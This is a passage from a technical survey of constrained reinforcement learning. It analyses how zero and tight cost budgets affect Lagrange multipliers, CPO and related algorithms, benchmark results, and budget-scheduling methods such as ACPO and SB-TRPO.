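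In their StarCraft experiments, a high multiplier also fails in a case where the costs are visible. Each lost unit costs 1, and if a battle ends with enemies alive, the team's surviving units usually add to the cost too. In a battle of eight units against eight with a zero budget, a PID controller reached a multiplier of 8.28, yet the cost was 8, the same as losing every unit. The controller's weight on the current excess was 1, so 8 of the 8.28 came directly from that cost. With λ fixed at 5, the agents avoided combat altogether, which also cost 8. The PID controller probably got stuck because a high multiplier discouraged fighting and the penalty for not fighting kept the multiplier high.

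Slow growth causes the opposite problem. With a step size of 0.00001 and a zero budget, λ rose linearly on two other StarCraft maps and was still below 1 after 100,000 interactions, while cost fell but stayed above zero. On a simulated robot with a tight positive budget, a step ten times larger met the limit but earned less reward. The step size therefore determines how many violations happen before λ is large enough and, at a zero budget, how much extra weight on cost remains afterward.

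### Caps on the multiplier

The obvious remedy is to cap λ. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, warn that a multiplier can grow very large before the agent learns to meet its constraint, and that this can destabilise training. They reverse the usual problem, so the agent minimises a cost, such as the force its motors apply, while meeting a minimum reward. They divide the combined objective by 1 + λ and cap λ so that the cost always keeps at least a small weight ε. If ε is 0.01, the cap is 99.

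They also start λ at its maximum, which is reasonable when later success can lower it, but under a zero budget it would stay there. They then learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that a problem in one state need not raise the penalty in every state.

P3O, the fixed-penalty algorithm that Dai and colleagues criticised, increases its penalty factor κ whether or not the agent has violated the constraint. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) multiply κ by a constant greater than 1 at every gradient step until it reaches a ceiling, κ_max. The penalty is zero when the predicted cost is within budget, but with a budget of zero, this happens only if the predicted cost is zero or less.

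The ceiling κ must be at least as large as the right multiplier, or the largest of them if there are several constraints, a condition that *CSPO* (2026) restates. But Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from reusing data from the previous policy grows in proportion to κ√δ, where δ is the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. If κ doubles, δ must fall to a quarter to keep that error from growing. They found that training was stable over a wide range of κ, and that standardising the advantages let one fixed value work well across tasks. Their two single-constraint tasks had limits of 50 and 0.5, so those results do not show that the same would hold at a limit of zero. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which applies P3O to a walking robot, uses a separate tunable κ for each constraint.

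Users can easily overlook whether a library caps λ by default. OmniSafe's ordinary multiplier has no upper bound unless the user supplies one. Its PID controller has a maximum penalty, but applies it only when two normalisation options are both off. One of these options is the usual division by 1 + λ, so a designer who uses that division and sets the maximum to 100 gets no cap. Even if the cap of 100 did apply with that division, reward would get only about 1% of the weight.

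The other option limits both the running sum and the multiplier to at most 1. If the multiplier is the weight on cost and the weight on reward is one minus the multiplier, a form that Stooke and colleagues describe, then a multiplier of 1 removes reward from the objective. With a gain of 0.01 on the running sum, the multiplier reaches 1 once the total excess cost is 100. Under a zero budget, that takes four updates at an average cost of 25, and the weight on reward never rises again.

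When OmniSafe's maximum does apply, it limits the multiplier but not the running sum behind it, so the sum can keep growing past the maximum. Control engineers call this integrator windup. Suppose the sum has reached 500, the maximum is 100 and the gain is 0.01. If the cost then drops to zero under a budget of 25, the sum falls by 0.25 per update. Ignoring the controller's other two terms, the multiplier stays at its maximum for the 1,600 updates the sum takes to return to 100. Under a zero budget the sum never falls, so the multiplier stays at its maximum.

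### How a cap changes the problem

A cap also changes what the agent is optimising. Suppose λ may take any value from 0 to Y. For a policy within the budget, the multiplier that lowers the Lagrangian most is 0, and for a policy over the budget it is Y. The best the agent can do against these multipliers is to maximise

J_R(π) − Y max(0, J_C(π) − d)

This is the exact penalty with Y in place of κ. If Y is below the right multiplier, the agent can gain more reward by exceeding the budget than it loses to the penalty, so it exceeds the budget.

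If the cap on the multiplier is too low, the agent can therefore violate the constraint even though the stated budget is still zero. With a cap of 100, for example, the agent takes the route past the shelf, because deterring it from that route would require a multiplier of at least 5,000.

In the speed problem, capping the multiplier at 100 has the same effect as raising the budget from 0 to 0.000025, where the right multiplier is 100. In general, when V(d) is smooth, a cap of Y raises the effective budget to the point where reward rises by Y per unit of extra budget. Nobody chooses this effective budget directly, and it depends on the scale of the rewards. In the speed problem, multiplying all rewards by ten makes the effective budget 100 times larger under the same cap.

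A cap can be better than unlimited growth if the budget is infeasible. In the example where falling boxes hit one robot in ten on the detour, an uncapped λ would eventually reduce reward's weight to zero. With a cap of 100, the agent still takes the detour, because the shortcut's extra 0.9 of expected cost outweighs its extra 0.5 of reward, and reward keeps enough weight to help the agent choose between equally safe detours. The agent then solves a reasonable problem, though not the one the designer specified.

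If the multiplier stays at its cap while cost remains above the budget, the budget may be infeasible, the cap may be too low, or the cost estimates may miss the actions that cause harm. Raising the cap and retraining can help tell these causes apart, since cost should fall noticeably only if the cap was too low.

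## What tight and zero budgets did to trained policies

Standing still is usually the easiest way for a robot to incur no cost, but on most benchmark tasks a careful robot could avoid the hazards and still collect reward. Policies trained against tight budgets often stand still anyway, because that behavior is easier to learn.

### How training arrives at an idle policy

An agent that keeps violating its constraint can lower its cost by learning to act safely near hazards or by no longer going near them. Wagner and colleagues give a small problem that distinguishes these responses. In the first state, action a leads to a second state, where a incurs a cost and action b does not. The best policy takes a and then b, which earns the full reward at zero cost.

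They use the problem to analyse CPO, but it also shows what a large multiplier does. Suppose that reaching the second state earns 1 and that taking a there costs 1. Let p be the probability of taking a in the first state and q the probability of taking a in the second. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is p, the expected cost is pq, and the agent maximises

p − λpq = p(1 − λq)

Training raises p only while q is below 1/λ. At λ = 1 this is always true, so the agent visits the second state more and more often and learns to take b there. At λ = 100, q must be below 0.01. Until it is, training lowers both p and q, and q falls more slowly as p shrinks because the agent learns about the second state only by visiting it.

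When p and q start at 0.5 and λ stays fixed, the ordinary policy gradient lowers p before raising it again. At λ = 10, p drops to 0.25. At λ = 100, it drops to about 0.028, or one visit in 36 episodes. It then recovers slowly because the gradient shrinks with p, and dividing the objective by 1 + λ shrinks the gradient by a further factor of about 100. With a policy learning rate of 1, returning to p = 0.5 takes more than 4,000 units of training time. With no penalty, going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 13.

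These figures assume exact gradients. With 20 episodes per epoch, an agent with p = 0.028 reaches the second state about once every two epochs, so errors in the cost estimates could easily outweigh what it learns there.

Under a positive budget, the multiplier falls while an idle policy is under budget. With SafePO's settings, it can go from 10 to 1 in about 260 epochs, which gives the agent an incentive to visit the second state again. Under a zero budget, the multiplier stays at 10 or higher, so the agent does not regain that incentive.

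### Why CPO never returns

CPO has no accumulated multiplier, but it does worse in the two-state problem. Its trust region limits the KL divergence from the current policy, and that divergence is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action the current policy sometimes takes. So q can get close to zero but never reach it, and the cost stays above a zero budget after every update. CPO therefore always takes its recovery step, which ignores reward and minimizes cost within the trust region.

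Wagner and colleagues prove that this step can never raise p. Suppose an update did raise it. A policy with the same change to q but the old value of p would be closer to the current policy, so it would also be inside the trust region. Its cost would be lower because the agent would reach the risky state less often. The original update therefore did not have the lowest cost, which contradicts the definition of the recovery step.

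The agent can never earn a larger share of the available reward than it started with. If p starts at 0.5, CPO earns at most half of the reward, and if p starts at 0.1, at most a tenth. The final policy is safe, but another equally safe policy earns all of the reward.

The proof assumes an exact value for the cost, but in practice CPO estimates it from a batch of episodes. If the batch has no violations, the estimate is zero, and CPO can go back to improving reward until violations reappear.

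### Limits of 0.5, zero and below zero

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. With a cost limit of 0.5, the average episodic cost of both algorithms fell to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still violated the constraint after training converged.

The limit of 0.5 and the customary 25 are on different scales. In the hazard tasks with the 0.5 limit, the cost of each step is how far the robot is past the hazard's edge, so a robot 0.1 units inside uses up the limit in five steps.

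The next experiments used limits of −0.1 and −1, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but it lost a lot of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to how each algorithm uses the limit. CPO compares its estimated cost with the limit at every update. At a limit of −1, even a batch without violations is over the limit, so CPO updates the policy only to reduce cost. At −0.1, a step that CPO predicts will lower the cost slightly can be enough to meet the limit, which may be why a few violations remained. Both limits keep CPO from going back to optimizing reward after a batch without violations.

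PPO-Lagrangian uses the limit only to update its multiplier λ, and He and colleagues argue that a negative limit applies roughly the same penalty as a zero limit. The division by 1 + λ may explain why, since raising λ from 9 to 19 increases cost's share of the weight only from 90% to 95%. Adam reduces the difference further because its step size depends little on how far the cost is over the limit. Over a long enough run, however, a negative limit should drive reward's weight toward zero, because it raises λ even when the policy has no violations.

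Their next experiment suggests that the cost signal was also part of the problem. They gave the agent a cost for every step that brought it closer to the nearest obstacle, instead of only for violations. PPO-Lagrangian then got close to zero violations with satisfactory reward, while CPO quickly became safe but lost reward. They then searched automatically for a better cost function.

### Ten algorithms at a budget of zero

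In a much larger test, Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing algorithms with a budget of zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 20 million steps with five seeds each. The navigation tasks were all at the hardest level. They compared these algorithms with their own method, SB-TRPO, whose safety bias sets how much each update must reduce cost.

Besides PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and P3O, the ten include CPPO-PID, which sets the multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' controller, and RCPO, an early method that updates its multiplier slowly. PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS project the policy back after an update in various ways. C-TRPO reshapes CPO's trust region to contain only safe policies, but still has a recovery step.

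Wagner and colleagues report safety probability and a second measure, safe reward, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. On Point Goal, the results were:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
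| P3O | 0.05 | 36 | 64% |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | 85% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |
| CPPO-PID | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

Safety mostly rises as return falls. The robot gains reward by approaching the goal and loses it by moving away, so a negative return means it did worse than if it had not moved. Even the four algorithms with clearly negative returns had violations in 12% to 19% of episodes.

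SB-TRPO's return of 2.4 was about 20 times TRPO-Lagrangian's at nearly the same cost, but still low. On the easier level of the same task, with a budget of 10, training with Spoor and colleagues' gradient-updated multiplier gave a return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1.

Safe reward counts an episode with a violation as zero, but it can still be high for a policy that often violates the constraint. On Point Goal, FOCOPS has a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO, 2.2 against 1.6, although two thirds of its episodes contained violations, because its safe episodes earned a lot. If returns are negative, a violation improves the score by replacing a negative number with zero. Wagner and colleagues therefore compare safe reward only among methods that are safe in at least half of their episodes, and safety probability only among methods with positive safe reward.

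On the Hopper Velocity task, by contrast, CPO reached a cost of exactly zero in the measured episodes with a return of 880, slightly above SB-TRPO's 860, so a zero budget does not always ruin CPO. A speed limit is probably easier to learn because the robot can observe its own speed and avoid a violation by slowing down a little. On Goal and Push, a robot incurs a cost only when it touches something, so most of its experience contains no information about near misses. Wagner and colleagues give this sparsity as one reason perfect safety is harder there.

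### Safe and idle, unsafe and poor, or split between seeds

The failures in these experiments are of several kinds, and a single average return cannot tell them apart.

Some trained policies were safe but did little of the task. On Hopper Velocity, C-TRPO was safe in every episode but had a return of 4.2, less than 1% of CPO's. On Car Circle, CPO and C-TRPO were safe in 99% and 97% of episodes but had returns of only 0.96 and 0.56, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 13. Videos from Wagner and colleagues show that the CPO and C-TRPO cars moved back and forth near the centre of the circle and did not learn to drive round it. In Car Goal, policies trained with the same two algorithms kept away from the area with the goals and hazards, and in Swimmer Velocity they sometimes swam backward or stayed in place.

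Measurements of the updates fit the recovery-step explanation. On Car Circle, most CPO and C-TRPO updates were around 90° or more from the reward gradient, so to a first approximation they did not improve reward. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60° to 70° from it. A step at 65° gains about 42% of the reward that an equally long step along the gradient would.

Some policies gave up reward without becoming safe. On Swimmer Velocity, PCPO finished with a return of −8.2, a cost of 73 and violations in 87% of episodes. On Car Push, CUP had a return of about zero and a cost of 85. In the Car Goal videos, the car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian was unproductive and still did not avoid hazards reliably. A large multiplier can produce this result if it outweighs the reward while the cost estimates are too uninformative to make the policy safe.

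On the Goal tasks, policies trained with CUP and FOCOPS earned the highest returns of any method by driving through hazards, which put them over the cost budget.

**Split between seeds.** On Hopper Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian's safety probability was 60%, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across seeds. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the spread can be this large only if the seeds are near the two extremes. With five seeds, about three must have been almost always safe and two almost never. PPO-Lagrangian's 58%, with a standard deviation of 44 points, suggests a similar split. On Swimmer Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 40 with a standard deviation of 60, so the average again doesn't describe a typical run.

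A designer who trains one policy and sees no violations might have had a lucky seed. Under a zero budget, early violations permanently affect the multiplier, so small differences at the start of training may grow into different final policies. Wagner and colleagues do not publish the multipliers for individual seeds, which would show whether this happened.

### The same algorithms at a budget of 15

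Wagner and colleagues reran four of the ten algorithms on four tasks with a budget of 15 to see how much the budget mattered. The table shows safe reward for three of the tasks, with safety probability in brackets.

| Algorithm | Budget | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 11 (81%) | −0.49 (78%) | 0.09 (79%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 15 | 6.8 (44%) | 0.29 (64%) | −0.18 (82%) |
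| RCPO | 0 | 10 (90%) | −0.48 (84%) | −0.01 (85%) |
| RCPO | 15 | 9.4 (61%) | 0.43 (60%) | 1.0 (71%) |
| CPO | 0 | 0.96 (99%) | −1.2 (77%) | −1.3 (86%) |
| CPO | 15 | 8.3 (54%) | 0.24 (61%) | 0.29 (69%) |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 0.54 (97%) | −1.4 (83%) | −2.2 (88%) |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 11 (69%) | 0.48 (58%) | 1.2 (66%) |

On Car Circle, the larger budget raised safe reward about ninefold for CPO and about twentyfold for C-TRPO, even though safe reward gives no credit for episodes with violations. Only the budget changed, so the zero budget had kept these two algorithms idle. Both also became much less safe. Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that the larger budget added little reward on the easier tasks holds on Car Circle for the two multiplier methods, but not for CPO and C-TRPO.

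On Swimmer Velocity, the fourth task, all four algorithms had violations in at least 99% of episodes at a budget of 15, which allows a little speeding in every episode. Their safe reward was therefore zero or nearly zero by definition. Wagner and colleagues do not report the plain return at this budget, so these results don't show how much extra speed the policies gained from the violations.

On Point Goal, C-TRPO at a budget of 15 and SB-TRPO without a positive budget gave similar results, with safe rewards of 1.2 and 1.6 and safety probabilities of 66% and 68%. Part of SB-TRPO's advantage on that task may therefore come from comparing the algorithms at a budget of zero, where the others do worst. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO remained safer, with 99% of its episodes safe compared with 69% for C-TRPO.

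Wagner and colleagues also estimate how much constraint violation an algorithm needs to make progress. The estimates are about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the velocity and circle tasks. The researchers note that these estimates depend on the algorithm and its settings, but they help explain why a budget of zero stalls an algorithm on one task and works on another.

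### Tight limits above zero

Performance suffered less in other experiments where the limit was small but positive. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) trained CPO on a control task with a discounted cost limit of 0.01. CPO found a safe policy within 100 to 150 episodes, but the policy was over-conservative, taking about 80 steps to finish the task compared with 47 to 50 for an unconstrained learner.

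In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to struggle with small cost limits, so the experimenters raised the limit to 0.5. Both algorithms still failed to converge within a million steps on four environments. On two simpler environments, CPO reached the best policy at roughly the permitted cost. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on those two, which the paper attributes to a slow multiplier. The results are averaged over only three runs.

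Tight limits do not always make policies overly cautious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that with an episodic limit near zero, an agent often either fails to improve or still incurs cost. On six tasks, they tested a different constraint, which limited the expected future cost from every state to 0.1. A multiplier method kept 90% or more of the unconstrained return on four tasks and 65% on a task with a speed limit, where it still broke the limit on 27% of steps. On the sixth, it earned more than the unconstrained agent. The multiplier had evidently not become large enough to enforce the constraint. Raising its learning rate was not a safe remedy, because they found that this could degrade performance dramatically.

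*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loosens the strict constraint at each state to a tolerance of 0.1 by default, to prevent overly conservative policies.

### Collapse that the budget did not cause

A policy can fail to earn useful reward for reasons other than a tight budget. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a multiplier version of Soft Actor-Critic collapsed on PointGoal1 at the ordinary budget of 25 when the policy's learning rate rose from 0.000005 to 0.0003. A second collapse came from the cost critic, which could predict negative costs even though costs in that setting cannot be negative. Training then favoured actions with ever lower predicted costs, and the predictions reached about −800 when the true range was 0 to 100. Restricting the critic to non-negative values fixed the problem.

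Even when the multiplier keeps cost near a positive budget, the policy can lose reward. On *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to its cost limits but often had the lowest reward of the methods tested. A PID-controlled multiplier met the limits consistently and usually earned more reward, so part of PPO-Lagrangian's loss came from how its multiplier changed during training.

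The cause of failure is less clear for the quadruped in He and colleagues' experiments. CPO with a limit of zero earned no meaningful reward with this robot, using either the original cost function or the one they found by search. Ray and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian also earned no reward with a four-legged robot at a budget of 25, so the difficulty of learning to walk under any constraint may explain both results.

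The same caution applies to Wagner and colleagues' comparison. They ran all ten baselines on SafePO's default settings, and defaults that work at a budget of 25 may work poorly at zero, especially the starting value and learning rate of a multiplier that cannot decrease. For their own method, they tried several values of the safety bias and then used the same one on every task. The numerical solver that computes their method's updates ran for 50 iterations, compared with 15 in the trust-region baselines.

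Their method, SB-TRPO, is also sensitive to implementation choices. For the main results, Wagner and colleagues estimated advantages from the observed totals of each episode. When they switched to learned critics and kept the safety bias at 0.75, safe reward on Point Goal rose from 1.6 to 5.0 and safety probability fell from 68% to 51%. On Swimmer Velocity, every episode stayed safe, but safe reward fell from 48 to 0.67. The change left the swimmer idle, even though SB-TRPO has no multiplier or recovery step.

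C-TRPO had the highest safety probability on either Goal task, at 89%, but its return was negative. No algorithm came near full safety on the hardest tasks, so Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, even to their own policies.

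## Changing the budget during training

A zero budget makes the multiplier large early in training, because every violation counts in full from the first update. In the two-state problem, a large multiplier drives the agent away from the second state before it has learned the safe action there. Several methods keep the constraint on expected cost but change the budget during training.

### Starting loose and tightening

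The simplest method starts with a large budget and lowers it to the required value on a preset schedule. In the two-state problem, the agent maximises p(1 − λq), where p is the probability of going to the second state, q is the probability of acting unsafely there, and λ is the multiplier. Training therefore raises p only while λq is below 1. If p and q start at 0.5 and the schedule keeps λ near 1, q falls to 0.01 in roughly 230 units of training time while p keeps rising. After that, λ can climb to about 100 without pushing p down. If λ is 100 from the start, p takes more than 4,000 units to return to 0.5.

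The loose budget still has to restrict the agent. If it is so large that λ stays at zero, the objective is p, and the agent has no reason to learn the safe action.

A schedule can also limit how far λ rises before the budget reaches zero. Suppose cost falls in a straight line from 100 to 0 over 100 updates, and the step size for λ is 0.01. A budget of zero adds 50 to λ over that time, while a budget that stays 10 below the current cost until it reaches zero adds about 10. But once the budget reaches zero, λ still grows without limit if exploration noise keeps the cost above zero.

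In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) tested a budget schedule on a simulated four-legged robot that follows speed commands under eight costs, each with a budget of 2. They trained it with Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which adds a barrier term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. The normalised reward was 0.85 with fixed budgets and 0.86 with the schedule, a difference well within the spread between seeds. With the schedule, reward was high while the budgets were loose and dropped as the budgets tightened. Ma, Ji and Gao cite earlier experiments in which schedules did better than fixed budgets, but object that a good schedule requires expert knowledge of the task.

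### Alternating between reward and cost

Ma and colleagues' own method, ACPO, sets the intermediate budgets from the results of training. It starts with a budget well above the required one and alternates between two stages:

- The max-reward stage raises reward while keeping cost within the current budget. The reward it reaches becomes a floor.
- The min-cost stage lowers cost while keeping reward above that floor. The cost it reaches becomes the next budget.

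If training solved each stage perfectly, the alternation would stop after one round. In the shortcut problem with a starting budget of 0.5, the max-reward stage reaches a reward of 0.75, and the lowest cost that still earns 0.75 is 0.5, so the budget stays at 0.5. The min-cost stage can lower the budget only when the max-reward stage leaves avoidable cost in the policy, as is common with neural networks.

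ACPO therefore needs a projection stage for when the alternation settles at the wrong cost. ACPO moves the budget a fixed fraction of the way to the required value, then changes the policy to the nearest one that meets the new budget. With a required budget of 0.2 and a fraction of one half, the budget in the shortcut problem goes from 0.5 to 0.35 and then to 0.275. If the policy has settled far below the required budget, ACPO raises the budget by the same rule and skips the projection.

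The guarantee covers only the alternation. In each round, the reward floor can fall by at most

√(2δ) γ (n₁ + n₂) ε / (1 − γ)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the largest numbers of updates in the two stages, and ε is the largest expected reward advantage of a new policy in any state. The same expression with the cost advantage limits how much the budget can rise. The expression is CPO's overshoot bound multiplied by the number of updates, so with 20 updates, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows a change of about 28,000 times ε. Ma and colleagues describe the updates as monotonic, but the bound allows the reward to fall and the budget to rise. They leave a guarantee for the projection stage to future work.

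The table shows return, with cost in brackets, on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. IPO uses the same barrier as ACPO but keeps the budget fixed, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adapting the budget.

| Task | ACPO | IPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.5 (26.9) | 25.5 (27.5) | 20.7 (21.0) | 19.8 (27.7) |
| CarCircle1 | 14.0 (24.3) | 13.9 (26.8) | 13.1 (151.6) | 13.8 (35.1) |
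| PointGoal1 | 22.4 (26.7) | 20.8 (27.9) | 23.3 (33.5) | 17.2 (26.4) |
| PointCircle1 | 27.1 (1.1) | 31.5 (6.2) | 24.8 (92.0) | 32.7 (12.9) |

ACPO's advantage over IPO on the first three tasks is small compared with the spread between seeds. On both Goal tasks, ACPO's average cost was over the budget. Ma and colleagues judge cost by how close it is to the budget of 25, so on CarGoal1 they rate 26.9 as better than PPO-Lagrangian's 21.0, the only cost under the budget. On PointCircle1, ACPO used about 4% of its budget and earned less than IPO. The method is supposed to prevent such over-conservative results. Ma and colleagues attribute this one to the task being simple.

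The evidence from the four-legged robot is better. ACPO reached a reward of 0.93, against 0.86 for the schedule and 0.85 for the fixed budgets, and its average costs were all under 2.

They did not test a zero budget, and the barrier would not work there because it is proportional to the logarithm of the difference between the budget and the estimated cost, so the cost must be strictly under the budget. If the projection stage closes only part of the gap each time, the budget approaches zero without reaching it, and the last rounds of training use ever tighter budgets.

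### Relaxing the constraint at a price

A schedule ends at the designer's number. Another approach lets training settle on a looser one if the designer's number costs too much reward. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes this approach, searching for the policy and the amount of relaxation together. In a simple version, the agent may raise the budget by any u ≥ 0 but pays a price that grows with the square of u:

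maximise J_R(π) − (α/2) u², subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u

The designer chooses α. At the best relaxation u, relaxing the constraint slightly more increases the reward and the penalty by the same amount. The reward gained per unit of relaxation is the multiplier λ, and the penalty added per unit is αu, so λ = αu.

This keeps the multiplier finite even when no finite multiplier is right for a strict zero budget. In the speed problem with a zero budget and α = 10, u is about 0.14 and λ is about 1.4. In the example where falling boxes make a zero budget infeasible, the same α raises the budget to 0.1, the agent always takes the detour, and λ settles at 1.

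But the agent also relaxes budgets it could have met. In the shortcut problem, a zero budget is feasible and lowers reward by only 0.5, yet with α = 10 the agent sets u to 0.05 and takes the shortcut in one episode out of 20. A quadratic penalty always has this effect when relaxation would raise reward, because the penalty for a very small relaxation is almost zero. A constant penalty per unit of relaxation avoids this if it is above the correct multiplier. It has the same effect as capping the multiplier, so setting it too low also raises the budget.

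The main objection is that the designer's requirement can be relaxed, and the reward function determines by how much. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten in the shortcut problem and leaves α at 10, u rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and the agent takes the shortcut half the time, even though the shortcut is just as dangerous as before. Wagner and colleagues likewise describe their rerun with a budget of 15 as an ad hoc relaxation that explicitly allows unsafe events.

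The objection is decisive for a requirement such as "never hit a person", since no increase in delivery speed justifies a collision. It is weaker for energy use or wear, where a designer may well accept more of either for much better performance. When the budgets cannot all be met, separate penalties for relaxing each one let the designer favor relaxing the energy budget over the collision budget. The designer should still review the final u, because it is the amount by which the system misses its specification.

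### A new target at every update

Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO keeps the final target at zero but sets a looser one for each update. Let π_k be the current policy and c_k the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach. The update picks the policy in the trust region with the highest reward that also satisfies

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β (J_C(π_k) − c_k)

The safety bias β is the fraction of the largest available cost reduction that the update must achieve. If the current cost is 10 and the lowest cost in the trust region is 6, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 7. The update can raise reward as long as it meets this target. Some policy in the trust region always does, so the method needs no recovery step. With β = 1, the update is the same as CPO's, except that it breaks ties in favour of reward.

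The convergence theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and an idealised update, which uses the exact reward and cost of every policy and finds the best policy in the trust region. If β is above 0 and at most 1, the cost converges to the lowest that any policy can reach. If β is also below 1, the reward converges to the highest among policies with that cost.

The proof shows why the reward result requires β to be below 1. If the reward stalled too low, a nearby policy with the lowest possible cost would earn more, and mixing a share β of it into the current policy would make the required cost reduction and raise reward. With β = 1, the update must make the largest cost reduction available, which may rule out this mixture.

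Unlike a multiplier, this update accumulates nothing. An infeasible zero budget is therefore harmless in theory, because the policy converges first to the minimum attainable cost and then to the best reward at that cost. The theorem does not cover how long this takes.

The practical version replaces the exact quantities with estimates:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the gradients of reward and cost.
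2. Compute the step that raises reward most and the step that lowers cost most, each within the trust region.
3. Mix the two steps, giving the cost step the smallest weight that achieves a fraction β of its predicted cost reduction.
4. Shrink the mixed step until the measured KL divergence is at most δ and the estimated cost does not rise.

Suppose the cost step would lower cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. With β = 0.75, the mixture must lower cost by 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight of about 0.83. If the reward step has no effect on cost, the weight is 0.75. If the reward step lowers cost by 1.5 or more, the weight is zero.

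The theorem for this version is much weaker. With exact gradients, a small enough step lowers cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. If the cost step also does not oppose the reward gradient, a small enough step does not lower reward. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches any particular limit, and the procedure's last step checks only that the estimated cost does not rise, not that it falls by the required fraction. When a batch contains no violations, the estimated cost gradient is zero and the update depends on reward alone.

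In the two-state problem, the practical update avoids CPO's trap. With p and q starting at 0.5, exact gradients and small steps, p first falls to about 0.4, because going to the second state less often is one of the most efficient ways to reduce cost. Once q is down to about 0.1, most of the cost reduction comes from lowering q, and p starts to rise. Under CPO, p never rises. With λ = 100, it rises only once q is below 0.01.

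According to the theorem, every β between 0 and 1 leads to the same final cost and reward. In the experiments, changing β traded safety against reward almost linearly, so those runs were far from the theorem's limit. The best β also depends on the implementation. Estimating advantages from observed episode totals with β = 0.75 gave about the same results as using learned critics with β = 0.8. SB-TRPO does not directly support arbitrary positive budgets, so it suits only designers who want the lowest possible cost.

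### Training below the stated budget

Multiplier methods usually guarantee a small violation, not zero violation. A designer can remove the remaining violation by training against a budget of d − κ instead of d, where the margin κ is at least as large as the expected violation. Bai and colleagues prove that this works for neural network policies, under assumptions about how well the network can represent good policies.

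The price of the margin depends on slack. Take the best policy for budget d and a policy with slack ξ, and follow the safer one in a share κ/ξ of episodes. The average cost is then at most d − κ, and the lost reward is κ/ξ times the difference in reward between the two policies. In the shortcut problem with d = 0.2 and κ = 0.05, the detour has a slack of 0.2, so the agent gives up a quarter of the 0.1 difference, or 0.025. Bai and colleagues' bound has the same form, with the reward difference replaced by its largest possible value:

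reward lost ≤ κ / ((1 − γ) ξ)

An additional term accounts for the limits of the network. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.1 reduces reward by at most 4 out of a possible 100 if the slack is 2.5, but by up to 50 if the slack is 0.2.

Less slack also requires a larger margin. For a single constraint, one term in the margin the proof requires is 2/((1 − γ)ξ√K), where K is the number of updates. The margin can't exceed the largest slack of any policy, or no policy would meet the tightened budget. If ξ is that largest slack, K must be at least 4/((1 − γ)²ξ⁴). At γ = 0.99, that is 40,000 updates for a slack of 1 and 400 million for a slack of 0.1. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but they show how quickly the method becomes impractical as the budget tightens.

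Their guarantee of "zero constraint violation" means only that cost averaged over all the policies produced in training stays within d, so individual policies may exceed it.

The only experiment used a small, randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. With a margin of 0.5 the violation disappeared, while without a margin it remained after 7,000 updates. Reward converged similarly in both runs.

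When the budget is zero, the method's tightened budget is −κ, which no policy can meet, so the multiplier keeps rising. Training against such a budget can eliminate violations but greatly reduce reward, as it did when He and colleagues trained CPO with a limit of −1.

Li, Shu and colleagues use a margin that shrinks with experience. Their algorithm assumes that an unfamiliar action has the highest cost and the highest reward consistent with the data, so the agent explores but stays within budget in every episode with high probability. The basic version needs the known, strictly safe starting policy mentioned earlier. If the agent knows such a policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still never exceed the budget. If it knows neither, it must first find such a policy, and its total violation stays below a constant however long training runs. Under a zero budget no such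 policy exists, so none of these versions applies.

### Policies that take the budget as an input

All these methods produce a policy for one final budget. A designer who does not know the right budget in advance, or expects it to change, can instead train a policy that receives the budget as an input along with the state. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that should have different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city.

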